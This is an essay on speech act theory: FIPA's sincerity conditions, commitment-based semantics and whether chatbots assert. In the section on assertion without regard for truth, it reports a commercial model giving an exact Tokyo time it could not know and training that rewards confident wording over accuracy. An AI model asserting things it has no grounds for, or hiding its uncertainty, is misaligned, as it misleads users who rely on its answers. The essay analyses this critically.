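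Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* is uncertain but thinks one of them more likely. So the sender, *i*, must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver, *j*, already has a view about it. The act is intended to make the receiver believe φ.

The condition about the receiver doesn't require the sender to find out what the receiver thinks. It rules out "inform" only if the sender already thinks the receiver has a view. The sender should instead use "confirm" if the receiver is uncertain about something true, and "disconfirm" if the receiver believes something false.

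In one of FIPA's examples, agent *i* tells agent *j* that it is raining today. The standard implies the following steps:

1. Agent *i* intends *j* to believe that it is raining, perhaps because *j* has asked. Since this belief is the rational effect of "inform", *i* forms an intention to send such a message.
2. The preconditions hold. Agent *i* believes that it is raining and does not believe that *j* already has a view.
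3. Agent *i* sends a message of type "inform", which names the sender and receiver and has the content "weather (today, raining)".
4. Agent *j* receives the message and may conclude that *i* believes it is raining and wants *j* to believe it too.
5. Agent *j* adopts the belief or not, depending on how far it trusts *i* to be sincere and reliable.

The message can therefore fail to have its rational effect and still be an "inform". FIPA notes that earlier work used Austin's term "perlocutionary" for this effect.

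### Why a lie is not an "inform"

Suppose that *i* has no belief that it is raining but sends the same message to keep *j*'s user indoors. For Searle and Vanderveken, this assertion is successful but defective. FIPA, however, holds that an agent can inform another only of what it believes. The standard is in this respect closer to Searle's original conditions for promising, which excluded Ruth's insincere promise.

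One could try to read the precondition as a rule about when agents may send a message, rather than as part of what defines the message. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) says roughly this, that a strictly compliant system permits an agent to send a message only if the preconditions hold. A lie would then still be an "inform", but one that breaks the rules.

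FIPA's logic doesn't allow this reading. One of its principles is that every agent, including the sender, believes that if an act has taken place, its lasting preconditions hold. In symbols, this is B(Done(a) → FP(a)). So if *i* informs *j* that it is raining, and knows that it has done so, *i* believes that the lasting preconditions hold. One of these is that *i* believes it is raining. FIPA also assumes that agents are never wrong about their own attitudes, so *i* does believe that it is raining. An agent that knows what it is sending therefore cannot inform insincerely.

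The principle also creates a problem for a receiver *j* that has good evidence that *i* is lying, because *j* cannot classify the message as an "inform" without concluding that *i* believes what it sent. Yet FIPA says that *j*'s response should depend on its trust in *i*'s sincerity. The informal version of the principle is more sensible because under it an observer is only *entitled* to believe that the preconditions hold, and an observer with evidence of a lie could lose that entitlement.

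The standard's history helps explain why it makes so little allowance for lies. FIPA drew heavily on ARCOL, a language that France Télécom developed for programs that answer a user's questions. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which submitted ARCOL for standardisation, describes the system behind it as based on a theory of communication and cooperation. A company that builds an information service can build it not to lie, but sincerity is much less safe to assume when a buyer's program bargains with a seller's.

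The preconditions also cause problems for honest agents. Suppose two programs have agreed on a price of 200 euros and one tries to close the deal by repeating "So the price is 200 euros." It can't use "inform" because it believes the other already knows the price, and it can't use "confirm" because the other isn't uncertain. As in Kissine's account of assertion, stating what both sides already accept does not count as informing.

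Another difficulty is that FIPA's rules forbid some ordinary questions. FIPA defines a yes/no question as a request that the receiver inform the sender either that φ or that not-φ, and an agent may ask only if it has no view about φ. But in FIPA's logic, as in Hintikka's, agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. A program that has the clues to a sudoku puzzle therefore already believes the solution, so it is not allowed to ask another program which digit goes in the top left square.

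Passing on a message raises the problem of the company spokesperson again. FIPA distinguishes two ways for one agent to speak for another. Under "strong" proxying, an intermediary that passes on an "inform" must itself believe the content. Under "weak" proxying, the intermediary need not believe the content, but it can only inform the final receiver that the original sender intends the information to reach that receiver. A spokesperson who has no opinion about the brakes could not inform customers that the brakes are safe, but she could tell them that the company wants to inform them of this. She avoids insincerity, but her announcement becomes a report about the company's intentions.

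In practice, programmers could ignore most of this. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* says that JADE, a platform for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the meaning of messages into account. The add-on checks, for example, that the content of an "inform" is a proposition and not an action. Without such an add-on, a programmer could label a message "inform" regardless of what the program believed.

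### Chaib-draa and Vanderveken's proposal

In *Agent Communication Language* (1998), Vanderveken and the computer scientist Brahim Chaib-draa propose Searle and Vanderveken's theory as a different basis for agent languages. They argue that it suits the design of communicating agents because it covers both the success and the satisfaction of speech acts. To make the theory usable in programs, they translate these two notions into the situation calculus, a logic of actions and their results.

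A situation is a complete state of the world. In the situation calculus, do(α, s) is the situation that results from performing action α in situation s, and Poss(α, s) means that α is possible in s. The calculus starts from an initial situation, S₀, and places one situation before another if agents can reach the second from the first. Since sending a message is also an action, a designer can describe a conversation as a series of situations in which each message changes the participants' beliefs or their obligations to each other.

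Berger and Pesty (2005), in *Towards a Conversational Language for Artificial Agents in Mixed Community*, describe the operators that Chaib-draa and Vanderveken added to this calculus to represent an agent's beliefs, wishes, goals, abilities, commitments, plans, intentions and obligations to other agents. Intention is defined in terms of commitment and planning, so a travel assistant that is committed to getting Ruth to Rome but has no plan for doing so does not yet intend to get her there.

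The definitions are recursive. As in the 1985 book, other forces are defined from the five primitive ones, so a designer doesn't have to define each message type from scratch. A request and an order both require the sender to wish that the receiver act, and both presuppose that the receiver can. They differ in whether the receiver may refuse.

Berger and Pesty use these operators to define a request. Suppose Ruth's assistant, *i*, asks the airline's program, *j*, to hold a seat. Let *a* be the action of holding it and p the proposition that *j* holds it. Slightly simplified, the conditions are:

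- bel(i, can(j, a, p)): the assistant believes that the airline's program can make p true by doing *a*.
- bel(i, Poss(j, a)): it believes that *a* is possible.
- wish(i, p): it wants p to be true.
- int(i, do(j, a)): it intends the airline's program to do *a*.
- ¬oblig(j, i, a): the airline's program has no obligation to the assistant to do *a*.

The last condition represents the option to refuse, but it is too strong. Tom can politely request that Ruth repay the 200 euros she owes him, although she is obliged to pay. A request differs from an order in that the speaker doesn't insist on compliance, and a speaker may choose not to insist on something he is owed.

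The request is satisfied if it succeeds and the airline's program then makes p true by holding the seat. Unlike the 1985 definition, this definition doesn't count the request as satisfied if the assistant never sent it.

### Conversations between people and programs

Chaib-draa and Vanderveken had suggested that their semantics could take account of an act's strength and the agents' roles, but included neither. Berger and Pesty add both as whole numbers attached to each message. One number shows how emphatically the sender performs the act, and the other represents the sender's position in a hierarchy, so a program can treat "Send me the report" as an order from a manager and a request from a colleague.

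Berger and Pesty wanted a language for "mixed communities", in which programs talk to people. They complain that FIPA offers only assertive and directive messages, so a program cannot promise, apologise or congratulate. With their definition of promising, a program can record what each participant has promised and check later whether they have done it. After a command, it can likewise check whether the hearer obeys.

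Berger later extended the work in *La communication entre agents de communautés mixtes* (2007), a doctoral thesis that Pesty and Vanderveken supervised. The thesis defines 32 acts, covering all five illocutionary points, and applies them to a recorded conversation between people. The range matters for programs such as online sales assistants, because customers complain and change their minds as well as ask for information.

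However, Berger and Pesty's definitions depart from the theory they are meant to apply. When they summarise Searle and Vanderveken, they say that a successful speaker must *express* certain mental states. But their success conditions for informing also require the speaker to be sincere, and they include similar conditions for requesting and promising. Their definitions therefore don't distinguish a defective act from a failed one.

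This change has a serious drawback in a language for talking to people. Suppose Ruth tells a shop's program "I promise to pay on Friday" and has no intention of paying. By Berger and Pesty's definition she has not succeeded in promising, so the program should leave her words off its list of promises, which gives her Hippolytus's excuse. It is also hard to see how the program could apply the definition, since it cannot tell whether she intends to pay.

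The definition of "inform" is stricter still, because it includes the truth of the content among the success conditions. If the airline's program honestly reports that a flight leaves at noon, but the flight leaves at one, the program has not informed anyone. Ordinary English offers some support for this, since people hesitate to say that someone was "informed" of a falsehood. But the definition blurs success and satisfaction, which the 1998 proposal was supposed to keep separate. Berger and Pesty also count an "inform" as satisfied only if the receiver believes it. Searle and Vanderveken would count a true assertion as satisfied even if nobody believes it.

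### The objection that nobody can check

Berger and Pesty were partly responding to Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who objected in 1998 to defining messages by the mental states of agents. Singh argued that a standard is useful only if people can test whether a program complies with it. When two programs fail to communicate, their owners need to find out which one is at fault. But checking whether a program complied with the definition of "inform" would require knowing what it believed, and Singh thought there was generally no way to determine that.

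Suppose a program sends the message that it is raining. One might say that it believes this if it contains a list labelled "beliefs" with "raining" on it. Most programs have no such list, so their designers could claim almost anything about what the programs believe. Even the list is poor evidence, because one program with "raining" on its list might close the windows while another does nothing, and it is then doubtful that they have the same belief. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* gives the example of old software wrapped in a layer of code so that it can exchange KQML or FIPA messages. Nobody designed the software with beliefs in mind, so there is no obvious place to look for them.

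The objection combines two difficulties. An outsider usually can't inspect a competitor's program, and even someone who can may not know which of its internal states to count as beliefs. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* solves the second difficulty for AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents, by defining messages in terms of the internal states of AgentSpeak programs. As a result, the definitions formally apply only to agents written in that language, whereas a standard was meant to connect agents of different kinds.

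People can't inspect each other's minds either, but courts still convict people of fraud on evidence such as an email in which a seller admits that a painting is fake. Similar evidence can exist for programs. If a log shows that a program read "dry" from its only weather sensor and sent "raining" a second later, its owner will find it hard to argue that the message was sincere. Singh's objection therefore shows that sincerity is a poor test for deciding, message by message, whether a program has informed another at all, but not that it is meaningless to call a program insincere.

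The objection is much stronger against FIPA than against Searle and Vanderveken. On their theory, an observer can know that a speaker has made an assertion without knowing what she believes. FIPA created the problem by making the belief a precondition. If it had required only that the sender express a belief, and had specified which messages express which beliefs, anyone who saw the message could have checked whether it met the requirement.

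### Public commitments

Singh's remedy was to define messages by their social effects. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* defends this approach and illustrates it with football. When the referee calls a foul, there is a foul, whatever the referee privately thinks, but a player who shouts "foul" doesn't change the state of the game. The effect of the call depends on the speaker's role and the rules of the game, both of which are public.

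For most messages, the relevant social effect is a commitment. Someone who wins an auction owes the price she bid, even if she never intended to pay. In the same way, a designer can define an "agree" message by the obligation it creates. FIPA instead defines "agree" as informing the receiver that one intends to do something. On this definition, a delivery program that agrees to bring a box and then drops the intention hasn't broken a commitment to the customer, because it only reported what it intended at the time.

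*Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (2024) treats commitments as fluents, which are facts that can start and stop holding over time. When Ruth's assistant requests a seat, it creates a conditional commitment that the airline's program will hold the seat if it accepts. If the program then sends "accept", the commitment comes into force. Other events can later end it, such as the program holding the seat. Anyone with a record of the messages can work out who is committed to whom, and to what, at each point, without knowing how the programs work.

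This approach no longer distinguishes a liar from someone who is mistaken. Suppose two programs each send the message that it is raining when it is dry. One relied on a faulty sensor and the other made the message up. If an "inform" commits the sender to the truth of the content, both programs have broken the same commitment. A program that makes up a message that happens to be true has broken no commitment. Philosophical commitment accounts have the same difficulty with Ruth's lie about the letter.

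Singh suggested that a group of agents could adopt public rules that partly take the place of sincerity. For example, a seller's program might have to quote the same price to every buyer within a certain period, which observers can check by comparing messages. But this check would not expose a seller that lies by telling every buyer "This is the lowest price I can accept" when it would accept less.

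Commitments are also less useful than beliefs for planning. An agent that tells another it will rain, to get it to take an umbrella, needs to predict how the message will change the other's beliefs. A list of commitments shows that the sender is answerable for the claim, but not whether the receiver will believe it. The designer must supply that prediction separately, probably using beliefs.

It can also be hard to check whether a sender has kept a commitment. An observer can confirm that a payment arrived, but there may be no evidence for or against a warehouse program's claim that a vase was undamaged when it left. Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, in *An Argumentation-based Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, think that neither semantics based on private attitudes nor social semantics is verifiable and flexible enough for complex interactions. They propose combining commitments with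 a level of argument-based reasoning. The buyer would then have some protection, because it could ask the warehouse's program for its reasons, although a liar could prepare reasons in advance.

### Recording what an agent has expressed

One can also keep the vocabulary of belief and intention but apply it only to what agents have made public. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* takes this approach, replacing private attitudes with social ones. It agrees with Singh that outsiders generally can't determine the attitudes of autonomous agents. It also grants that commitments are fully verifiable, but argues that they are not yet formalised or understood well enough.

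On this approach, sending the message about rain makes it public between *i* and *j* that *i* has presented itself as believing that it is raining, whether or not *i* has that belief. If *i* later tells *j* that it is dry, without withdrawing the first message, *j* can point out that the two conflict. The record supports more of FIPA's original reasoning than a list of commitments does, because it still contains beliefs and intentions, and much the same logic applies to them.

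This is very close to Searle and Vanderveken's condition for success, without the condition for non-defective performance. It also makes it fairly clear what expressing a belief is, at least for programs, since the standard can list which messages express which attitudes.

The public record of what agents have expressed is a poor guide to what they will do. A trading program that has expressed the belief that a share price will rise may still not buy the shares, and another program that relied on the record might lose money. Two agents can also put something on the record that both privately reject, as when negotiators agree to describe a failed meeting as productive. If each conversation has its own record, an agent can tell one buyer that it has three tickets left and another that it has thirty without contradicting itself in either record.

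The accounts give different results when an agent sends the message "it is raining" to a receiver who has no view about the weather. In both columns of the table, it is actually dry.

| Account | Sender doesn't believe that it is raining | Sender mistakenly believes that it is raining |
|---|---|---|
| Searle and Vanderveken | Successful but defective | Successful and sincere, but not satisfied |
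| FIPA | Not an "inform" | An "inform" |
| Berger and Pesty | Not successful | Not successful |
| Public commitments | Commitment broken | Commitment broken |
| Public expression | Belief expressed | Belief expressed |

Only Searle and Vanderveken's account treats both messages as the same kind of act and still explains how the lie differs from the mistake. The two public accounts leave out that difference so that every verdict can be checked, which may be a reasonable trade-off for a marketplace where the main question is who has to pay.

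### Honesty and truth in Sartre's *The Wall*

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) relaxes FIPA's sincerity precondition, which makes lying impossible, so that lies can be studied. In its model, a speaker can utter an "inform" with any content. The program then compares the content with what the speaker believes, to see whether the utterance is honest, and with the facts, to see whether it is true.

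Their main example is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangist soldiers are interrogating Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is actually at the cemetery. Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid. When the soldiers press him, he names the cemetery, believing that this is also false. They go there, find Ramon and kill him.

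The two tests give four types of utterance:

| Type | Does Pablo believe it? | Is it true? | What Pablo could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Nothing, since he is wrong about where Ramon is |
| Erroneous truth | Yes | No | "He is at his family's house" |
| Objective lie | No | No | "He is in Madrid" |
| Erroneous lie | No | Yes | "He is at the cemetery" |

Searle and Vanderveken's theory already allows for these combinations. Pablo's statement about the cemetery, for example, is successful, defective and satisfied. Under FIPA's definition, he hasn't informed the soldiers, even though they have learned what they wanted to know.

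Icard and colleagues implement the tests with two lists of facts, one for what Pablo believes and one for how things are. The rule for dishonesty is:

dishonest(p, σ) ← utter(p, q, N, inform(σ)), ¬σ in Pablo's beliefs

Here p stands for Pablo, q for the soldiers, N for the round of questioning and σ for the content. Under the rule, Pablo is dishonest if he informs the soldiers of something his beliefs do not support. The rule for falsity is the same except that it uses the list of actual facts instead of his beliefs.

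The program also contains rules for the consequences of Pablo's statements. If the soldiers find a statement credible, they check the place he names, and if Ramon is there, they kill him. The program applies these rules to Pablo's beliefs to derive the consequences he expects, and to the facts to derive the actual ones. When Pablo names the cemetery, he expects the soldiers to find nobody and punish him for lying. If he had honestly named the family's house, he would have expected Ramon to die, but the soldiers would have found the house empty.

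The model tests honesty and truth separately, and it needs both tests to apply moral theories that disagree about the same statement. Under an absolute rule against dishonesty, both lies are wrong, even though one turned out to be true. If we judge by actual consequences, the lie about Madrid is permissible, but the lie about the cemetery is wrong because it leads to Ramon's death.

The program's test for honesty is cruder than the ordinary notion. It treats anything missing from Pablo's list of beliefs as something he takes to be false, so it can't represent a speaker with no opinion. It would class the indifferent tour guide as dishonest, as Searle and Vanderveken do. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The program also doesn't represent an intention to deceive, so if Pablo sarcastically said "He's on the moon", expecting nobody to believe him, it would class the remark as a lie.

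The model also does not answer Singh's objection. Icard and colleagues know what Pablo believes because they wrote the list of beliefs themselves. A company that builds an agent with an explicit list of beliefs could run the same test and might catch the agent lying. A customer, who sees only the agent's messages, can at best check whether they are true.

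## Whether language models can meet the conditions

Icard and colleagues could test Pablo's honesty because they had written a list of his beliefs. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such list. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then adjust it so that people rate its answers more highly. This produces a very large set of numbers, and nobody wrote any of them to represent the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Yet if Tom asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, it will answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and he will probably rely on the answer.

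### One answer, three verdicts

By Searle and Vanderveken's definition, a chatbot succeeds in asserting that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it expresses that proposition, represents it as being the case, presupposes that it has reasons for the proposition, and expresses a belief in it. The assertion is non-defective if the chatbot also has those reasons and that belief. The assertion can therefore be unsuccessful, successful but defective, or successful and non-defective.

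| Verdict | Does the chatbot express the belief? | Does it have the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | No | Makes no difference |
| Successful but defective assertion | Yes | No |
| Non-defective assertion | Yes | Yes, and it has reasons too |

On the middle verdict, that a chatbot makes assertions but has no beliefs, the chatbot would be lying whenever it answered a question, even when it correctly told Tom about Canberra. This is because Searle and Vanderveken define a lie as a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. The verdict may still seem a natural compromise, since their theory allows for speakers who lack the beliefs they express.

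By the postulate of possible sincerity, a speaker can express a belief only if there is a possible world in which she has it. The middle verdict is therefore open to someone who thinks that this chatbot merely happens to have no beliefs, but not to someone who thinks that such a program could never believe anything. The latter must either conclude that the chatbot can't express a belief, and so has asserted nothing, or reject the postulate.

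The verdict also depends on what it means to express a belief. On Bach and Harnish's definition, the chatbot would have to intend Tom to take its words as a reason to think it has the belief. On Kissine's, its words need only represent a belief, which they seem to do just as well as a geography teacher's. If expressing a belief means committing oneself to having it, the verdict depends on whether anything can bind a chatbot to a commitment.

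### Real and "as-if" beliefs

Searle's own views favour the first verdict. He distinguishes mental states that something really has from states that we ascribe to it only "as if" it had them. A man who has crossed a desert is really thirsty, but a gardener who says her lawn is thirsty means only that it is dry and needs watering. Searle treats the meaning of words and maps as a third case. A page in an atlas really is about Australia, but only because people use it that way. On this view, the chatbot has only an "as if" belief about Canberra, and its sentence really is about Canberra, but only because people use the words that way.

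Searle's main argument that computers don't understand anything is the Chinese Room, from 1980. He imagines sitting in a room with English instructions that tell him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program is in the same position. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) quotes his explanation that he understands English because he is "a certain sort of organism" with a certain biological structure.

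If Searle is right, the chatbot doesn't intend its sentence about Canberra to be true or false, so the sentence has no more force than Ruth's "It's raining" when she is testing a microphone.

The contrast between real and as-if states is clear for lawns but harder to apply to chatbots. Saying a lawn is thirsty explains very little about what it does. Suppose one internal state leads a chatbot to name Canberra as Australia's capital, to send Tom there when he wants to see its parliament, and to correct him when he says Sydney. Calling that state a belief would explain a good deal. Searle would reply that this usefulness is irrelevant, because he ties real mental states to consciousness. The first verdict then depends on whether a chatbot could be conscious, which the theory of speech acts can't settle.

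### Arguments from missing intentions

Several philosophers reach the first verdict by arguing that models lack intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, the chatbot doesn't even express the proposition that Canberra is the capital. An obvious reply is that "Canberra" names a city in English, whatever produces the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a reply of this sort, that a model can defer to other speakers for the meanings of its words.

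In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) cite Reto Gubelmann as another philosopher who thinks that chatbots lack the intentions speech acts require. Gubelmann's argument relies on the difference between a malfunction and a deliberate wrong. If a chatbot gives a hunter useless advice about deer, we can say that it malfunctioned. A human adviser could give bad advice by mistake or on purpose, but Gubelmann thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot did so on purpose, to protect the deer.

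Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, assume that models have no illocutionary intent and use them as a control group for studying people. They collected 179 comments from Reddit forums about *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and dogs, and 4,045 human replies. They had GPT-3.5 write 537 replies in the style of a forum member, and measured how much of each comment's meaning one could recover from a reply. The model's replies stayed significantly closer to the comments than people's replies did. Rosen and Dale attribute the difference to intentions that people have and the model lacks.

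This result doesn't support the assumption behind it. The researchers asked the model for a single paragraph in reply to the comment, and its developers had trained it to give answers that people find acceptable. Either the request or the training could have kept its replies close to the comment, whether or not it had intentions. A bored human ghostwriter with the same instructions might also have stayed on topic.

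Another argument is that models don't understand other minds. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models can't learn or understand causal relations. It takes a theory of mind to be a causal theory, so it concludes that models lack one and therefore can't perform speech acts. As an objection to Searle and Vanderveken, the argument is weakest in its last step, from lacking a theory of mind to being unable to perform speech acts. Searle's early analysis of promising required the speaker to intend that the hearer recognise what the speaker is doing, but the four conditions of success in the 1985 book don't mention such an intention. Williams and Bayne add that the classic accounts may set mental demands that even much ordinary adult conversation doesn't meet.

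There is also some evidence that models have states resembling intentions. Williams and Bayne describe work by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in language models that correspond to tasks such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital. The researchers could start or interrupt a task by intervening on these states, so the states do part of what an intention does. But a state that makes a model name capitals falls short of an intention to tell Tom about one.

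### The case for assertion

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take assertion by chatbots seriously. The first is that people keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function. The second is that chatbots seem to do different things with words. People mind a false sentence in reply to a factual question, but not in a story they asked for. The third is that a chatbot can usually defend an answer, explain it, avoid contradicting it in the next line and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong.

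Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more open than most to the idea that machines can make assertions. They suspect that current theories of assertion are too closely tied to incidental features of human communication, and predict that a more abstract theory would cover machines too. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither supply such a theory nor show that it would be better than existing ones.

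In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) discusses an example that Freiman and Miller use to defend machine assertion. They ask why, if an airport employee makes an assertion by announcing something over a loudspeaker, a computer that makes the same announcement doesn't. Passengers learn the same thing from both, apparently in the same way.

Almotahari notes that someone impressed by this case could grant that computers have no beliefs or intentions, and call what they do "quasi-assertion". The concession would matter little if Tom learned about Canberra from the chatbot in fundamentally the same way as he would from a teacher. Almotahari argues that Tom doesn't, because a person who passes on knowledge by assertion must be able to cooperate with the hearer. Cooperation requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the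 other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.

Almotahari argues from fairness that chatbots lack discursive respect. If Ruth takes care to get things right for Tom in a conversation and he doesn't do the same for her, he is taking advantage of her. Discursive respect therefore has to be mutual. If the chatbot had it for Tom, he would owe it respect in return, and Almotahari thinks that he owes it none. He concludes that the chatbot isn't a cooperative speaker and can't assert anything. If quasi-assertion also depends on cooperation, the chatbot can't quasi-assert either. If quasi-assertion doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way from humans.

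Anyone who is unsure what we owe to chatbots will be unsure about this argument too. The argument also leaves open whether chatbots can meet Searle and Vanderveken's conditions. Almotahari uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, and grants that others might use the word more broadly. Searle and Vanderveken do. Their conditions include nothing about passing on knowledge or respecting the hearer, so a chatbot could fail Almotahari's test and still meet them.

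In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) allow that machines might be able to make assertions but deny that current language models do. They require that a system produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model also trained to give correct answers may meet it, but still fails the second.

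According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, because users learn how reliable a chatbot is and training adjusts it to human ratings. They illustrate the need for the third with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it has no interests that criticism could harm. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that chatbots have interests either.

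This bears on commitment accounts of expression. When Ruth commits herself to something, Tom gains a right to hold her to it, and she has a reason to care whether he does. Tom can tell a chatbot that it was wrong, and it will apologise, but it is hard to say what the chatbot has lost. Still, requiring a speaker to have something to lose may be too strict. A dying man can tell his nurse where he hid a key, although he will be dead before anyone can think less of him if what he said was false.

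One could instead say that the company behind the chatbot makes the assertion, as a car company does through its spokesperson. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to an eight-year-old girl's request for flour at a shop when her father has sent her to ask for it. The father is responsible for the request. But nobody at the company chose the sentence about Canberra, or even saw it. Williams and Bayne think the comparison works best where an organisation has agreed to stand behind whatever a system produces, such as a police department whose machine issues traffic fines. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't settle who is responsible for what they say. He concludes that we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility.

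### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne propose a status between the first two verdicts. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when an adult asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word, and she has little grasp of what other people think or of what they may hold her to. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and compare it to the first hesitant steps of a child who can't quite walk. They think chatbots are also proto-asserters, though with different strengths and weaknesses. For example, a chatbot, unlike a toddler, can defend an answer at length.

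Williams and Bayne prefer this to Mallory's (2023) view, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in a kind of make-believe. On Mallory's view, Tom treats the chatbot as a speaker the way a child treats a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a level with pocket calculators, which would differ only in being less convincing props. Mallory could reply that make-believe can still be a good way to find things out. Tom learns the capital of Australia even if he is only pretending that someone told him.

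Searle and Vanderveken's theory as it stands doesn't allow for proto-assertion, because a speaker either performs an act or doesn't. The theory could be changed to let a speaker meet each condition of success to some degree. However, a single number for how far an utterance is an assertion would hide differences between speakers. For example, a toddler might understand her words poorly but care a great deal about telling the truth, while a chatbot might understand its words well but care little about telling the truth. It seems more useful to say which conditions a chatbot meets and how fully.

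### Assertion without regard for truth

DeVilling (2025) supports the middle verdict in *The Polite Liar*, holding that language models have no beliefs but do make assertions. DeVilling describes an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo. The model gave an exact time, although it had no access to a clock. When the user questioned this, it apologised and admitted that it couldn't know.

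The answer about Tokyo is defective even if we leave belief aside. A speaker who makes an assertion presupposes that she has reasons for it, and the model had none. This defect is much easier to establish than a missing belief, because we only have to find out whether the model had access to the time. The model arguably does have something like reasons for its answer about Canberra, since its training text presumably named the capital many times.

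DeVilling blames the training method, in which developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. People tend to prefer full, confident answers to admissions of ignorance, so the model learns to sound confident. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Both are lying by Searle and Vanderveken's broad definition, so their theory would need a further distinction to separate the two.

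Raters often know when an answer is wrong and mark it down, and Butlin and Viebahn point out that developers also train some models specifically for correctness. It is therefore too strong to claim that this kind of training takes no account of truth. DeVilling more defensibly says that people's preferences reward confidence as well as accuracy, and that an answer can have one without the other.

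In another of DeVilling's examples, a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence in each and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it words every answer as "The answer is X", so a user can't tell these answers from ones that are almost certain. Searle and Vanderveken's theory can explain the problem, because a plain assertion expresses a belief of medium strength and a conjecture expresses a weaker one. If the model's confidence is too low for a plain assertion, its answer is defective by their informal definition, though not by their formal one, which ignores how strong the speaker's belief is.

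The example also makes it harder to maintain that models have no beliefs. If a model's confidence goes up and down with its accuracy, and we can criticise its wording for not matching that confidence, then the confidence functions in some ways like a belief.

### Knowing the rule

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models recognise what is wrong with Moorean sentences, in which a speaker asserts something and denies believing it. The 12 models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

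The researchers chose 200 propositions about ordinary objects, such as "The side gate is closed". They turned each into a Moorean sentence, a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't") and an unproblematic sentence ending "but that's okay". The models had to imagine a speaker called Robin sincerely making each statement and judge whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the unproblematic sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People give the same ranking, and so did every model except Haiku with reasoning.

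A model might do this just by memorising that sentences ending "but I don't believe that" are bad. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the sentences and inserted other material between the two halves. No model family accepted the changed versions more often than the originals, although a few individual models did.

In another test, the researchers changed the speech act but kept the words, making Robin the pupil who reads the first half from a worksheet. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The classroom setting alone doesn't explain this, because when Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" without reading out the first half, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by only 10 without. Acceptance of the unproblematic sentence rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Most of the models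 therefore responded to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

The next part of the study asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about what a speaker would say. It uses the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model in which a listener works backwards from a speaker's words to her situation. For a Moorean sentence M and a situation *s*, the listener's probability is:

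L₁(s | M) ∝ P(s) × S₁(M | s)

P(s) is how likely situation s was before Robin spoke, and S₁(M | s) is how likely she would be to say M in that situation. If she would never say M in some situation, S₁(M | s) is zero, and the listener should rule that situation out however likely it was beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations, which differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and whether she was asserting, reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. Using 50 of the propositions, they asked each model two sets of questions. In the first set, they gave the model the situation and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences, which shows how the model predicts a speaker will behave. In the second, they gave it the sentence and asked how likely each situation was, which shows how it interprets what a speaker says.

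The models' answers as speakers often didn't match their answers as listeners. Robin, like Luke, has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. As speakers, most of the models had her say that it isn't safe, which follows the belief norm but goes against her evidence. Most of the Qwen models, all the Gemma models and Haiku also ruled out the Moorean sentence for her. Yet when given that sentence as listeners, the same models accepted that she might be in this situation.

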